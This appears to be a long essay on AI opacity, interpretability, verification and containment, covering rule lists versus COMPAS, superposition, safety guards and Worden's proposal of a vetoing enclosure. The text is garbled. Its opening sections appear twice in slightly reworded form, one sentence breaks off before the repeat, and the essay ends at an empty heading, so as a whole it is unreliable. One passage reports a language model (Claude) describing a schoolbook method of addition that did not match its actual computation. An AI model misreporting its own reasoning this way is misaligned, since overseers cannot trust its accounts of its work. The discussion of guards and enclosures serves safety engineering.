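# Must AI systems be black boxes? Interpretable design, proof of correct behaviour and the containment of failures

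## What is a black box, and what does it mean for a system to work correctly?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal workings they do not understand well enough to explain its behaviour. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists a transistor, an algorithm and the human mind as examples. A neuroscientist can record the light and sound that reach a person and watch the person duck when someone swings a bat, yet still have only a sketchy account of what happened in between. Neural networks, the systems behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), are also black boxes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the developers of Claude, the company's language model, do not understand how models do most of what they do.

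Researchers and engineers disagree about whether AI systems must be black boxes. Some hold that the opacity and unreliability of modern AI follow from how companies build it, and that other designs would avoid both. Others hold that both come with any large system that learns its behaviour from data. The disagreement covers whether people can make such systems understandable, whether anyone can show that a system behaves correctly in every situation, and whether engineers can keep the failure of a learned part from spreading through the rest of a machine. Engineers have had to define "understandable", "correctly" and "failure" more precisely than everyday speech does.

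### How a neural network comes by its behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers, the weights. Training is the procedure that sets them. A toy case with two weights has the essential steps. Suppose a firm runs delivery robots and wants to predict how many minutes a trip will take from the number of blocks and the number of street crossings. The simplest possible network, a single artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

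minutes = w₁ × blocks + w₂ × crossings

Both weights start at 1. One trip in the firm's records covered 4 blocks and 2 crossings and took 14 minutes. The formula gives 6 minutes, which is 8 too few. The training procedure raises each weight by the error times the input that weight multiplied, times a small factor, here 0.025, that keeps the steps short. This raises w₁ by 0.025 × 8 × 4 = 0.8 and w₂ by 0.025 × 8 × 2 = 0.4. With weights of 1.8 and 1.4, the formula gives 10 minutes, which halves the error. The computer repeats the step with the next recorded trip, which covered 1 block and 3 crossings and took 9 minutes, then returns to the first trip and continues until the corrections are too small to matter. For these two trips, the weights settle at 2.4 and 2.2.

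The firm's engineers chose the form of the calculation, the measure of error, the size of the steps and the trips to learn from, but the arithmetic produced the weights, 2.4 and 2.2. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise describes the company's staff as designing the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. A large language model applies the same process on a much larger scale, with billions of weights in many layers, each of which takes the previous layer's results as input. Its training examples are passages of text in which it must predict the next word.

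The toy model also shows how little a good fit to the examples settles about inputs unlike them. If the firm had recorded only the 14-minute trip, the same procedure would have ended at weights of 2.6 and 1.8, but weights of 3 and 1 fit that trip equally well. For the other trip, the first pair predicts 8 minutes and the second predicts 6, when the true time is 9. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in safety-critical computing, call it a "hope" that a system which works on its training examples will work on all similar ones.

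A person can understand the trained toy model because its weights are simply 2.4 minutes per block and 2.2 minutes per crossing. A large network spreads what it has learned across many of its billions of weights, so no single weight can be interpreted this way.

### Secrecy, lack of training, and complexity

People call systems opaque for largely unrelated reasons. One reason is secrecy, as with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. Its vendor does not disclose the formula. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) counts such proprietary models as black boxes, along with functions "too complicated for any human to comprehend", and wants courts and hospitals to give up both. But secrecy ends once the owner publishes the formula,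 which may turn out to be quite simple.

A system can also be opaque because the reader lacks training. Nearly all of a lift's passengers would be unable to follow the program that runs it, though the engineer who wrote it can. Teaching and better writing both help. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk framework, recommends that developers fit their descriptions of a system to the user's role, knowledge and skill.

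Complexity can make a system opaque even when nobody is hiding anything and every reader is an expert. A company can publish all the weights of a network, and specialists still can't work out by reading them why the network gave one answer and not another. This is the kind of opacity in dispute, and it is not limited to neural networks. A system with too many parts may be hard to understand even if each part is legible. MIRI raises the case of a system with 100,000 hand-written logical rules, each of them legible, and leaves open whether anyone could follow the whole more easily than a probabilistic model with 100,000 parts.

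### Interpretable models and explained models

Designers can rule out complexity before training starts. A model is interpretable by design when a person can read the parts that compute its output. The two-weight formula meets this definition, and so does a short list of if-then rules that Rudin compares with COMPAS. A learning program found the three rules in the data. They predict rearrest from a person's age and number of past crimes, and a judge can apply them by hand. Rudin says that the makers of such models constrain their form so that they are useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the subject. For example, the makers might limit a model to a few variables, or require that the predicted risk never falls as some quantity rises. She adds that no single definition will suit every field, and that models range from fully transparent to lightly constrained.

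The alternative, called post-hoc interpretability, is to train the model without any such constraint and try to explain it afterwards. Rudin criticises the form in which a second, simpler model imitates the outputs of the first. She argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, users would not need the original. If it agrees with the original nine times in ten, one explanation in ten is false and nobody knows which. This argument holds for an imitation meant to cover the whole model. It is weaker against a partial statement, such as that a certain input has no effect on the output, which can be entirely true without replacing the model.

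Her other objection seems to me more serious for imitations. It applies even when the outputs match, since an imitation can produce them in a different way.

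## What is a black box, and what does it mean for a system to work correctly?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose behaviour they cannot explain from its internal workings. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists a transistor, an algorithm and the human mind as examples. A neuroscientist can record the light and sound that reach a person and watch the person duck when someone swings a bat, but still have only a sketchy account of what happened in between. Neural networks, the systems behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), are also black boxes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the developers of Claude, the company's language model, do not understand how models do most of what they do.

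Researchers and engineers disagree about whether modern AI has to be opaque and unreliable. Some hold that these flaws follow from how companies build it, and that other designs would avoid both. Others hold that they come with any large system that learns its behaviour from data. The disagreement covers whether people can make such models understandable, whether anyone can show that a system behaves correctly in every situation, and whether engineers can keep the failure of a learned part from spreading through the rest of a machine. Engineers have had to define "understandable", "correctly" and "failure" more precisely than everyday speech does.

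### How a neural network comes by its behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers, the weights. Training is the procedure that sets them. A toy case with two weights has the essential steps. Suppose a firm runs delivery robots and wants to predict how many minutes a trip will take from the number of blocks and the number of street crossings. The simplest possible network, a single artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

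minutes = w₁ × blocks + w₂ × crossings

Both weights start at 1. The firm recorded a trip of 4 blocks and 2 crossings that took 14 minutes. The formula gives 6, which is 8 too few. The training procedure then raises each weight by the error times the input that weight multiplied, times a small factor, here 0.025, that keeps the steps short. So w₁ rises by 0.025 × 8 × 4 = 0.8 and w₂ by 0.025 × 8 × 2 = 0.4. With weights of 1.8 and 1.4, the formula gives 10 minutes, which halves the error. The computer repeats the step with the next recorded trip, which covered 1 block and 3 crossings in 9 minutes, then returns to the first trip and keeps alternating until the corrections are too small to matter. For these two trips, the weights settle at 2.4 and 2.2.

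The engineers chose the form of the calculation, the measure of error, the size of the steps and the trips to learn from, but nobody at the firm chose the weights 2.4 and 2.2, which came out of the arithmetic. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the company's own work in the same way, with staff designing the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. A large language model is much larger, with billions of weights in many layers that each take the previous layer's results as input. Its training begins with predicting the next word in passages of text.

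The toy also shows that a good fit to the examples may establish very little about accuracy on inputs unlike them. If the firm had recorded only the 14-minute trip, the same procedure would have ended at weights of 2.6 and 1.8, but weights of 3 and 1 fit that trip equally well. For the trip of 1 block and 3 crossings, the first pair gives 8 minutes and the second gives 6, while the true figure is 9. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe it as a "hope" that a system which works on its training examples will work on all similar ones.

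A person can understand the trained toy model because it counts 2.4 minutes for each block and 2.2 minutes for each crossing. A single weight among the billions in a large network can't be interpreted this way, because the network spreads what it has learned over many weights.

### Secrecy, lack of training, and complexity

People call systems opaque for largely unrelated reasons. One reason is secrecy. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, and its vendor keeps the formula secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts such proprietary models as black boxes, alongside functions "too complicated for any human to comprehend". But publishing a secret formula ends the secrecy, and the formula may turn out to be quite simple.

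A system can also be opaque because the reader lacks training. Nearly all of a lift's passengers couldn't follow the program that runs it, but the engineer who wrote it can. Teaching and better writing both help. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, recommends fitting descriptions of a system to the user's role, knowledge and skill.

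A system can be opaque because of its complexity, even when nothing is hidden and every reader is an expert. If a company publishes all the weights of a neural network, specialists still won't be able to work out from reading them why the network gave one answer and not another. The dispute over black boxes is about this kind of opacity, which is not limited to neural networks. A system whose parts are each easy to read may still be opaque if it has too many of them. MIRI describes a system with 100,000 logical rules, and leaves open whether it would be any more transparent than a probabilistic model with 100,000 nodes.

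### Interpretable models and explained models

One response to complexity is to rule it out before training starts. A model is interpretable by design when a person can read the parts that compute its output. The two-weight formula meets this definition, as does a list of three if-then rules that Rudin compares with COMPAS. A learning program found the rules in the data. They predict rearrest from a person's age and number of past crimes, and a judge could apply them by hand. The makers of such models constrain their form, for example by allowing only a few variables or by requiring that the predicted risk can only rise as some quantity rises. Rudin adds that no single definition of interpretability will suit every field, and that models lie on a spectrum from the fully transparent to the lightly constrained.

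The alternative, called post-hoc interpretability, is to train the model without any such constraint and try to explain it afterwards. Rudin criticises the form in which a second, simpler model imitates the outputs of the original. She argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, users could discard the original and keep the imitation. If it matches the original nine times in ten, one explanation in ten is false, and the user cannot tell which. The argument holds for an imitation meant to cover the whole model. It is weaker against a partial statement, such as that a certain input has no effect on the output, which can be entirely true without replacing the model.

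Even an imitation whose outputs match the original's can compute them differently. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin thinks the inference was a mistake. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern of scores from those two factors alone. She prefers to call such imitations summaries of predictions.

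A language model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong in a similar way. When researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found that it calculates the rough size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The answer was right, but the explanation, though plausible, did not describe the actual calculation. The researchers found the mismatch with a post-hoc method that looks for patterns of activity inside the network. They warn that this method captures only a fraction of the computation and that some of the mechanisms it shows may be artefacts of their tools, so Rudin's worry about unfaithful explanations applies to it too.

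An interpretable model is not necessarily reliable. NIST lists the two properties separately and, following an international standard, counts an item as reliable if it meets its requirements throughout a stated period of use in stated conditions. A delivery robot whose only rule is "cross when the light is green" is easy to understand, but it will cross on green even if an ambulance is coming. An opaque network might handle the same crossing safely for years. People can judge either system by testing it and counting the results, but they can also examine the readable one for mistakes before it makes them.

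### Correct according to what?

A system can work as required only if somebody has stated the requirements. A specification states precisely what a system must and must not do, and under which conditions. A system is correct only relative to a specification. The self-driving industry calls these conditions the operational design domain. For a delivery robot, they might be paved footpaths, daylight or street lighting, and no snow.

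A household smoke alarm works correctly if it sounds in time when there is a fire, but no laboratory can test it on every possible fire. The American standard for smoke alarms, UL 217, prescribes particular test fires, which included smouldering and flaming wood and paper. Roberts (2018), in *New Tests for Smoke Alarms and Detectors*, recalls that forty years earlier furnishings were made mainly of natural materials such as cotton; manufacturers have since turned to synthetics, including polyurethane foam. According to UL's *Smoke Alarm Fire Testing Research*, smoke from burning foam differs from the smoke in the existing tests. Staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission wrote in a letter about the standard that they knew of incidents in which functional alarms had not sounded early enough for people to escape (CPSC, 2014).

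An alarm could therefore meet its specification and still fail its owner, so the specification was lengthened. UL's *Enhanced Safety Standards Released* describes more than 250 revisions, the most significant of which are two foam fire tests and a cooking test. The cooking test checks that an alarm doesn't go off needlessly, which matters because people disable alarms that bother them. It consists of broiling hamburgers, and Cleary's *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms* examined whether that one test represents the range of things people cook. Saying that a system "works in all situations" still means only that it works in all situations of a kind someone has specified.

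Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification is showing, ideally by proof, that a system meets its specification, for example, that the alarm sounds in time for the prescribed fires. Validation is showing that the specification captures what people need, for example, that the prescribed fires resemble the ones that start in homes. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues make the same distinction when they define failure in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They say a service fails either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

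Bloomfield and Rushby point out that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate but validation cannot, because verification compares one precise description with another, while validation compares a description with the world. They think assumptions about a system's surroundings are often the hardest and most error-prone part of the whole process. They also split verification into three tasks, which the robot can illustrate. Its makers' requirement, that it never run into a pedestrian, concerns what happens in the street. Their specification describes what the machine must do, which is cut the motor within a tenth of a second when the distance sensor reads less than half a metre.

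- *Intent*: the makers must show that the specification secures the requirement, given the robot's speed and its braking distance.
- *Correctness*: they must show that the finished program does what the specification lays down.
- *Innocuity*: they must show that whatever else is in the program, such as unused functions from a software library, does no harm.

A trained network fits the innocuity task badly, since no engineer derived any of its weights from a requirement in the first place.

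### Fault, failure, containment region and guard

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although "fault" and "failure" mean much the same in ordinary speech. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

Suppose the robot finds its way with a camera and a neural network whose training pictures contained no glass doors. The gap in what the network has learned is a fault, which lies dormant as long as the robot stays on the footpath. When the robot enters an office lobby, the network marks a closed glass door as open space, which puts an error in the robot's map. The error does no damage if the robot turns off towards the lifts, but if it drives straight on, it hits the door, and that is a failure. The planning program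 that chose the route may have had no flaw. It acted on a false map from the vision program, so the failure of one component reached the next as a fault from outside.

A fault containment region is a part of a system isolated so that a fault inside it cannot corrupt the parts outside. In the robot, the brake might have its own computer, memory and battery, so that a crash in the vision computer cannot overwrite the brake's data or drain its power. This isolation does not help with the glass door, because the false map travels through the proper channel in the proper format.

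The robot needs a guard for that, a simpler and better understood component that checks or overrides an untrusted one while the system runs. The guard could be an ultrasonic sensor wired to the brake, which stops the robot whenever something solid is within half a metre, whatever the planner has commanded. Its program may be a few dozen lines long, short enough for engineers to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as general practice in safety engineering, where designers separate the parts that deal with hazards from those that do the everyday work, and keep the hazard-handling parts as small and simple as they can.

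The choice of sensor matters as much as the program. A laser rangefinder might miss the door too, since its beam can pass through clear glass, like the light that reaches the camera. The two sensors looked independent, but they would then fail together from one cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure. An ultrasonic sensor could detect the door because its pulse bounces off the glass.

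## Why are today's systems opaque, and is that a choice?

Training adjusts a neural network's weights only to reduce the error in its output, and nothing in the procedure favours a network that people can read. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, Rudin says the field designed machine learning this way so that the algorithm would handle the data and people wouldn't need to.

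### Many interiors for the same output

Two networks that give the same outputs have the same error, so measuring error gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The delivery firm's formula had this problem when the firm knew of only one trip, and the problem is much harder to resolve for large networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on data held back from training but can behave very differently in use. Its examples include medical imaging and clinical risk prediction.

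Even complete data would not determine what happens inside a network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture records the network's output for every possible input. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by picking the ones they found interesting. The researchers gave the second the same structure and random starting weights, then trained it conventionally until its picture looked identical.

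The two networks were organised very differently inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's activity was a patchwork that became symmetric only at the last layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open or close the mouth, while doing so in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

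The tangle is therefore not necessary for that output. But the experiment doesn't isolate the tangle's cause, since the bred network also grew from smaller ones, under human guidance and without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that conventional training methods must always produce tangles, and nobody has an established way to train a large network as Picbreeder's visitors bred a small one. Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials, but in three more it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. The researchers acknowledge that such signs fade in larger models and suspect that the tangle remains, though less tangled internals would also explain the improvement.

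### Several features in one neuron

A feature is a property of the input that a network records, such as whether a text is in French. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, which makes networks harder to read than if each neuron recorded only one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names, and adds that this is not necessarily a failure of training.

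The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposes that a network stores more features than it has room to keep apart. Suppose a network has one number to record how strongly a street photograph shows an ambulance and how strongly it shows a cow. It can add the ambulance's strength and subtract the cow's, and the next layer can treat a positive result as an ambulance and a negative one as a cow. An ambulance of strength 0.8 with no cow gives 0.8, so the next layer gets both right. If a cow of strength 0.5 is also present, the result is 0.3, and the network underestimates the ambulance and misses the cow. But if each appears independently in one photograph in a hundred, they appear together in only one in ten thousand, so sharing the number reduces accuracy very little.

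*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), confirms the arithmetic for such cases. As the two features become rarer, a readout that cuts off negative values recovers both almost perfectly, while one that only multiplies and adds leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. The number of directions available for features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons if the directions can overlap somewhat.

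Larger networks may not eliminate mixed neurons, because lack of room isn't the only cause. Shi and colleagues describe how the random weights at the start of training can place several features on the same neuron, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A later pressure to keep few neurons active can preserve this arrangement. Neurons can also look mixed when the network keeps its features apart but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. The survey warns that mixed responses alone aren't enough to identify the cause. The cause affects how far opacity is a choice. Engineers could perhaps remove an accident of the starting weights, but any network of limited size that must record a great many rare features can gain by having them share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that polysemantic neurons will carry over from its small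 models to real ones, but makes much less confident claims about how networks learn and arrange them.

### The bitter lesson

Developers could have programmed in their own knowledge instead of using learned networks, and for decades many tried. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues that this approach lost to methods that relied on computing power. He cites the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course some twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers likewise discarded hand-made descriptions of edges and shapes. He reasons that because computing keeps getting cheaper, built-in knowledge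 helps for a while and then holds a system back.

This history explains why companies build large networks, but it counts against building in knowledge by hand, which is different from making a system readable. Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest are readable even though a program learned them from data. Sutton says that human knowledge and computing power need not conflict, though in practice they tend to. He also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", because the world they represent is, and this is a stronger objection to a readable general system. If he is right, a network that captured enough of the world would be too complicated to follow however its makers trained it. But the essay's evidence is about performance, and Sutton doesn't test how much of that complexity a better-organised network could make readable.

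### The case for opacity as a design choice

The opposing view has commercial as well as academic defenders. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, writes that AI systems are becoming more opaque "precisely because of the way they are built". He runs Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models and so has an interest in the claim. Guide Labs blames training for narrow measures, such as next-word prediction, without regard for interpretability. The conclusion that developers could design out both opacity and unreliability requires four premises.

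1. *Opacity comes from the training objective*, taken broadly to include any constraints on the network. This would be false if networks trained to be readable became as tangled as ordinary ones once they grew large enough to be useful.
2. *Developers can change the objective at a tolerable cost.* A gap in ability that kept widening as models grew would defeat this premise, and Sutton's history is a reason to expect one.
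3. *People can specify and check the behaviour that matters.* The evidence against this would be systems that pass every check and then do harm of a kind nobody had managed to write down, or important properties that no feasible check could establish.
4. *Engineers can contain what they cannot check.* This fails if some harmful outputs look acceptable to every guard simple enough for engineers to verify.

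The premise about the objective has some experimental support. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest part of each network that could do the task was roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. When the researchers disabled those parts and left the rest intact, performance on the tasks collapsed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a large fraction of individual weights, which it could not do for ordinary models. That fraction includes the zeros, which need no explanation, but also a substantial share of the remaining weights. Both results come from an altered training method, so they are evidence against the idea that every learned network must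 be equally tangled. The drawbacks of such training, and whether it scales, are separate questions.

Part of the conclusion can also still hold if some premises are false. Containment might work even if large networks always remain opaque, and researchers who manage to interpret a network may find that it has learned the wrong thing.

### Kroll on understanding software through its purpose

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no software is wholly opaque. People can understand a system by asking what its makers built it to do, how they built it, and why they rejected the alternatives. They can also measure its inputs, its outputs and the effects of its use. Kroll doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, since aircraft systems are complex and still come with robust guarantees. Their designers begin with a property that must always hold, for example that a pilot's control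 always moves the right surface. From this they may derive a requirement for several actuators, so that the others can move the surface if one fails.

In the aircraft example, an investigator can trace the reasons for the second actuator back to the pilot's need to control the plane. For a weight in a language model, the investigator can trace the value only to the training procedure, which would have produced different weights from a different random start. Knowing that the company wanted a helpful assistant doesn't tell the investigator whether the model's next answer will be right.

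Kroll grants that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand. He still calls the barrier illusory, because someone chose to apply the method without working out what it should capture, and because careful experiments or new data might supply enough understanding. If a system's controllers deploy inadequate technology anyway, he calls it malpractice. His argument is a sound reply to a company that pleads ignorance, but it is about whether anyone should have used the network and leaves open whether anyone can understand it.

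Measurement does extend to learned systems. Without access to the secret formula behind COMPAS, ProPublica's audit found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. But Kroll concedes that audits aren't guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism. His examples, such as credit scoring and advertising, also have a purpose against which an auditor can measure results. He wrote before the wide use of general-purpose chatbots, which people constantly put to new purposes.

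### Boiten on systems without meaningful parts

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, believes that engineers cannot manage current AI systems responsibly. He spent twenty years on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to show that software meets its specification. These methods depend on compositionality, the principle that people can understand a whole from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Compositionality lets one team build and verify a component and another team use it without looking inside.

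In a large neural network, a precise formula describes each neuron, but the formulas and the wiring do little to explain what the network does. Boiten calls such behaviour emergent, and regards emergence as almost the exact opposite of compositionality. Because the network has no parts whose meaning relates to its function, engineers can't develop it piece by piece or describe it first in outline and then in detail. The network also can't explain its answers, because it has no explicit model of the knowledge behind them. Human supervision adds little, because the supervisor can only work through the input again from scratch.

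The usual methods of testing also fail. Programmers run unit tests, which check one component at a time, but a network has no components to check. They also measure coverage, the share of a program that their tests have exercised. If no test has run the robot's low-battery routine, a coverage tool will show this. Boiten says that the whole network takes part in every computation, so a similar measure would not show which parts remain untested. Programmers can still test the complete system, but it has too many possible inputs to try them all. Many systems also vary their answers at random, so a system that answers correctly once may answer the same input wrongly the next time.

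Repairing a network is no easier, because retraining may change its behaviour anywhere, whereas a programmer can often correct a fault in ordinary software by rewriting one routine. The delivery firm's two-weight formula has the same problem. With weights of 2.4 for blocks and 2.2 for crossings, it predicts 12 minutes for a new trip of 5 blocks and no crossings. Suppose the trip actually takes 10. One training step lowers the weight for blocks to 2.15, which brings the prediction down to 10.75 minutes. But the same change lowers the prediction for the firm's first trip from 14 minutes, which was correct, to 13. Boiten expects retraining a network with billions of weights to introduce new errors that nobody can easily find.

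He concludes that professionals should not use current systems in any serious application, and calls AI safety "an intellectually dishonest enterprise" when all its techniques rest on testing. Parts of the argument are too strong. Kroll points out that engineers can make even randomised systems reproducible, and a developer can rerun old test questions after retraining, though this won't show which untested answers have changed. The claim that these systems lack meaningful parts describes single neurons better than it describes the small working parts that researchers found in weight-sparse models. But those parts perform simple tasks, and engineers would need much more than that from a component they could verify once and reuse elsewhere.

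Boiten's verdict covers "current AI systems", by which he means those based on large neural networks, including most generative AI. He says their obstacles are foundational and that more data and effort will not remove them, though he would be happy to be proved wrong. He does not extend the verdict to every possible network. He would love to see compositional neural networks, though this appears hard, and he thinks hybrids should be possible. Hybrids might generate explicit models of knowledge or levels of confidence, or work with conventional data retrieval or theorem proving. He also accepts current networks as components with a limited scope, where the rest of the system can reliably detect and manage their errors, and in fields such as weather prediction, where people never expected certainty.

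In an essay for Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba argues that nobody can ever explain a deep network, because a neuron combines its inputs irreversibly. If it outputs 0.87, infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could have produced that number. But anyone with access to the network can look up the weights and record the inputs, so they don't need to work backwards from the output. Addition is irreversible too, since 12 could be 5 plus 7 or 4 plus 8, yet people understand addition. Saba also points out that the recorded numbers have no obvious meaning, which makes explanation difficult but not impossible.

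### Worden on theories and enclosures

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that tests mainly give engineers confidence in a theory of a device, which they then use to predict how it will handle untested cases. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests, but the next entry might still be wrong, because the only theory of the program is the table itself. People trust a pocket calculator because a compact theory shows that its method works for any pair of numbers.

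Worden argues that the only complete theory of a large neural network is its list of billions of weights, and that the only way to derive a prediction from the list is to run the network. A slight change in the input might completely change the output, so a network that passes one test may still fail on a similar case. Further training can improve average results, but it only makes the theory more complicated. Worden therefore considers large networks intrinsically unreliable, and thinks that neither future engineers nor a superintelligent AI could find a tractable theory of one.

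Worden concludes too quickly that because we lack a simple, complete theory, we lack any general knowledge. If a network's last step limits its output to between 0 and 1, every output will lie in that range, whatever its billions of weights are. Similarly, a steam locomotive, Worden's own example, is a complicated machine, but engineers can safely assume that it almost never leaves the rails. Tests can also support a statistical claim without a theory of the mechanism. If someone drew 1,000 multiplications at random from those that users will request, and the table got all of them right, they could be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 requests in 1,000. This reasoning breaks down when use changes or an attacker picks the inputs, and for some machines 3 failures in 1,000 would be far too many.

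Worden proposes enclosing the network in a controlling system that can veto its outputs. Engineers would build this system with conventional software and prove that the whole is safe even if the network produces bad outputs. For a language model, the controlling system would sit between the model and the user, translate their words into explicit facts, and compare these with a model of the world. It would block anything it couldn't interpret or that might be unsafe.

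Worden acknowledges that the enclosure would be hard to build, because it would have to predict effects on people as well as on objects, and theories of human behaviour are much less reliable than those of physics. He calls modelling the social world a "daunting research challenge" and says that translating ordinary language into explicit facts is at the frontier of research. He proposes starting with a narrow range of permitted conversations and widening it slowly.

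## Does interpretability cost accuracy, and does it make a model more reliable?

Worden would keep the opaque network and build a controlling system around it, whereas Rudin would replace it with a readable model, at least where a mistake can deprive people of their liberty or harm their health. Her proposal is attractive only if the readable model performs about as well, and she calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. As an example of this belief, she reproduces a chart from DARPA, the American military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as interpretability rises. The chart's axes have no units, and the curve isn't based on data.

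Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, usually tables with columns such as age, debt or blood pressure. She says that when such data is well prepared, deep networks often do no better than much simpler models.

### The case for readable models in high-stakes decisions

Besides accuracy on past data, Rudin's case rests on how people use a model. A judge has to combine a COMPAS score with facts that it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the score omits this, and a readable formula would show them. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries about each defendant. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, then 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent, of the forms will contain at least one mistake. A model with three inputs gives far fewer chances for typing errors.

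Rudin also objects to the incentives. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistyped entry, while the company that sold the score loses nothing and profits from keeping the formula secret. She therefore considers a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the stronger rule would require deployers to prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists. Few could do this, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

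Rudin concedes that readable models take more work. Designers need to know the field well enough to decide what "readable" should mean there, and the computer has the harder problem of finding a model that is both accurate and small. She told Quanta Magazine that the effort isn't really worthwhile for something like advertising.

### Three rules against COMPAS

The rule list that Rudin compares with COMPAS predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It uses sex as well as age and past offences:

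1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) explains how it can find the best possible list without trying them all. CORELS scores each list by adding a small penalty for each rule to the share of training cases the list gets wrong, and looks for the list with the lowest score. Suppose the penalty is 0.005 and the best list so far scores 0.350. If the first three rules of another list misclassify 34 per cent of all training cases, that list will score at least 0.340 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.355 however it continues, because later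 rules can't change how earlier rules have classified a case. CORELS can therefore discard every list that begins with those three rules. Once it has examined or discarded every possible list, it has proved that the lowest-scoring list it found is the best of its kind on the training data.

Angelino and colleagues used the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, 46 per cent of whom faced a new charge within two years. They divided the records into ten parts, learned a list from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The resulting lists, which differed slightly from the one above, were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test parts, so the two methods tied.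 Neither is impressive, since always predicting no new charge would be right 54 per cent of the time.

The comparison is a reason not to buy COMPAS, but it doesn't show whether complexity improves accuracy, because COMPAS may not be complex. Rudin infers from its documentation that the formula would be interpretable if the vendor published it. The rule lists also matched the accuracy of random forests, which is a more relevant result because random forests combine the votes of many decision trees and are too complicated to read.

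Readability did not make the predictions fair either. The rule lists had much the same racial disparity in their errors that ProPublica found in COMPAS. But being able to read the rules makes a possible reason easier to see. The rules depend on past crimes, and the black defendants in these records had 4.4 on average, compared with 2.6 for the white defendants.

### Why a simple model may be as good as a complicated one

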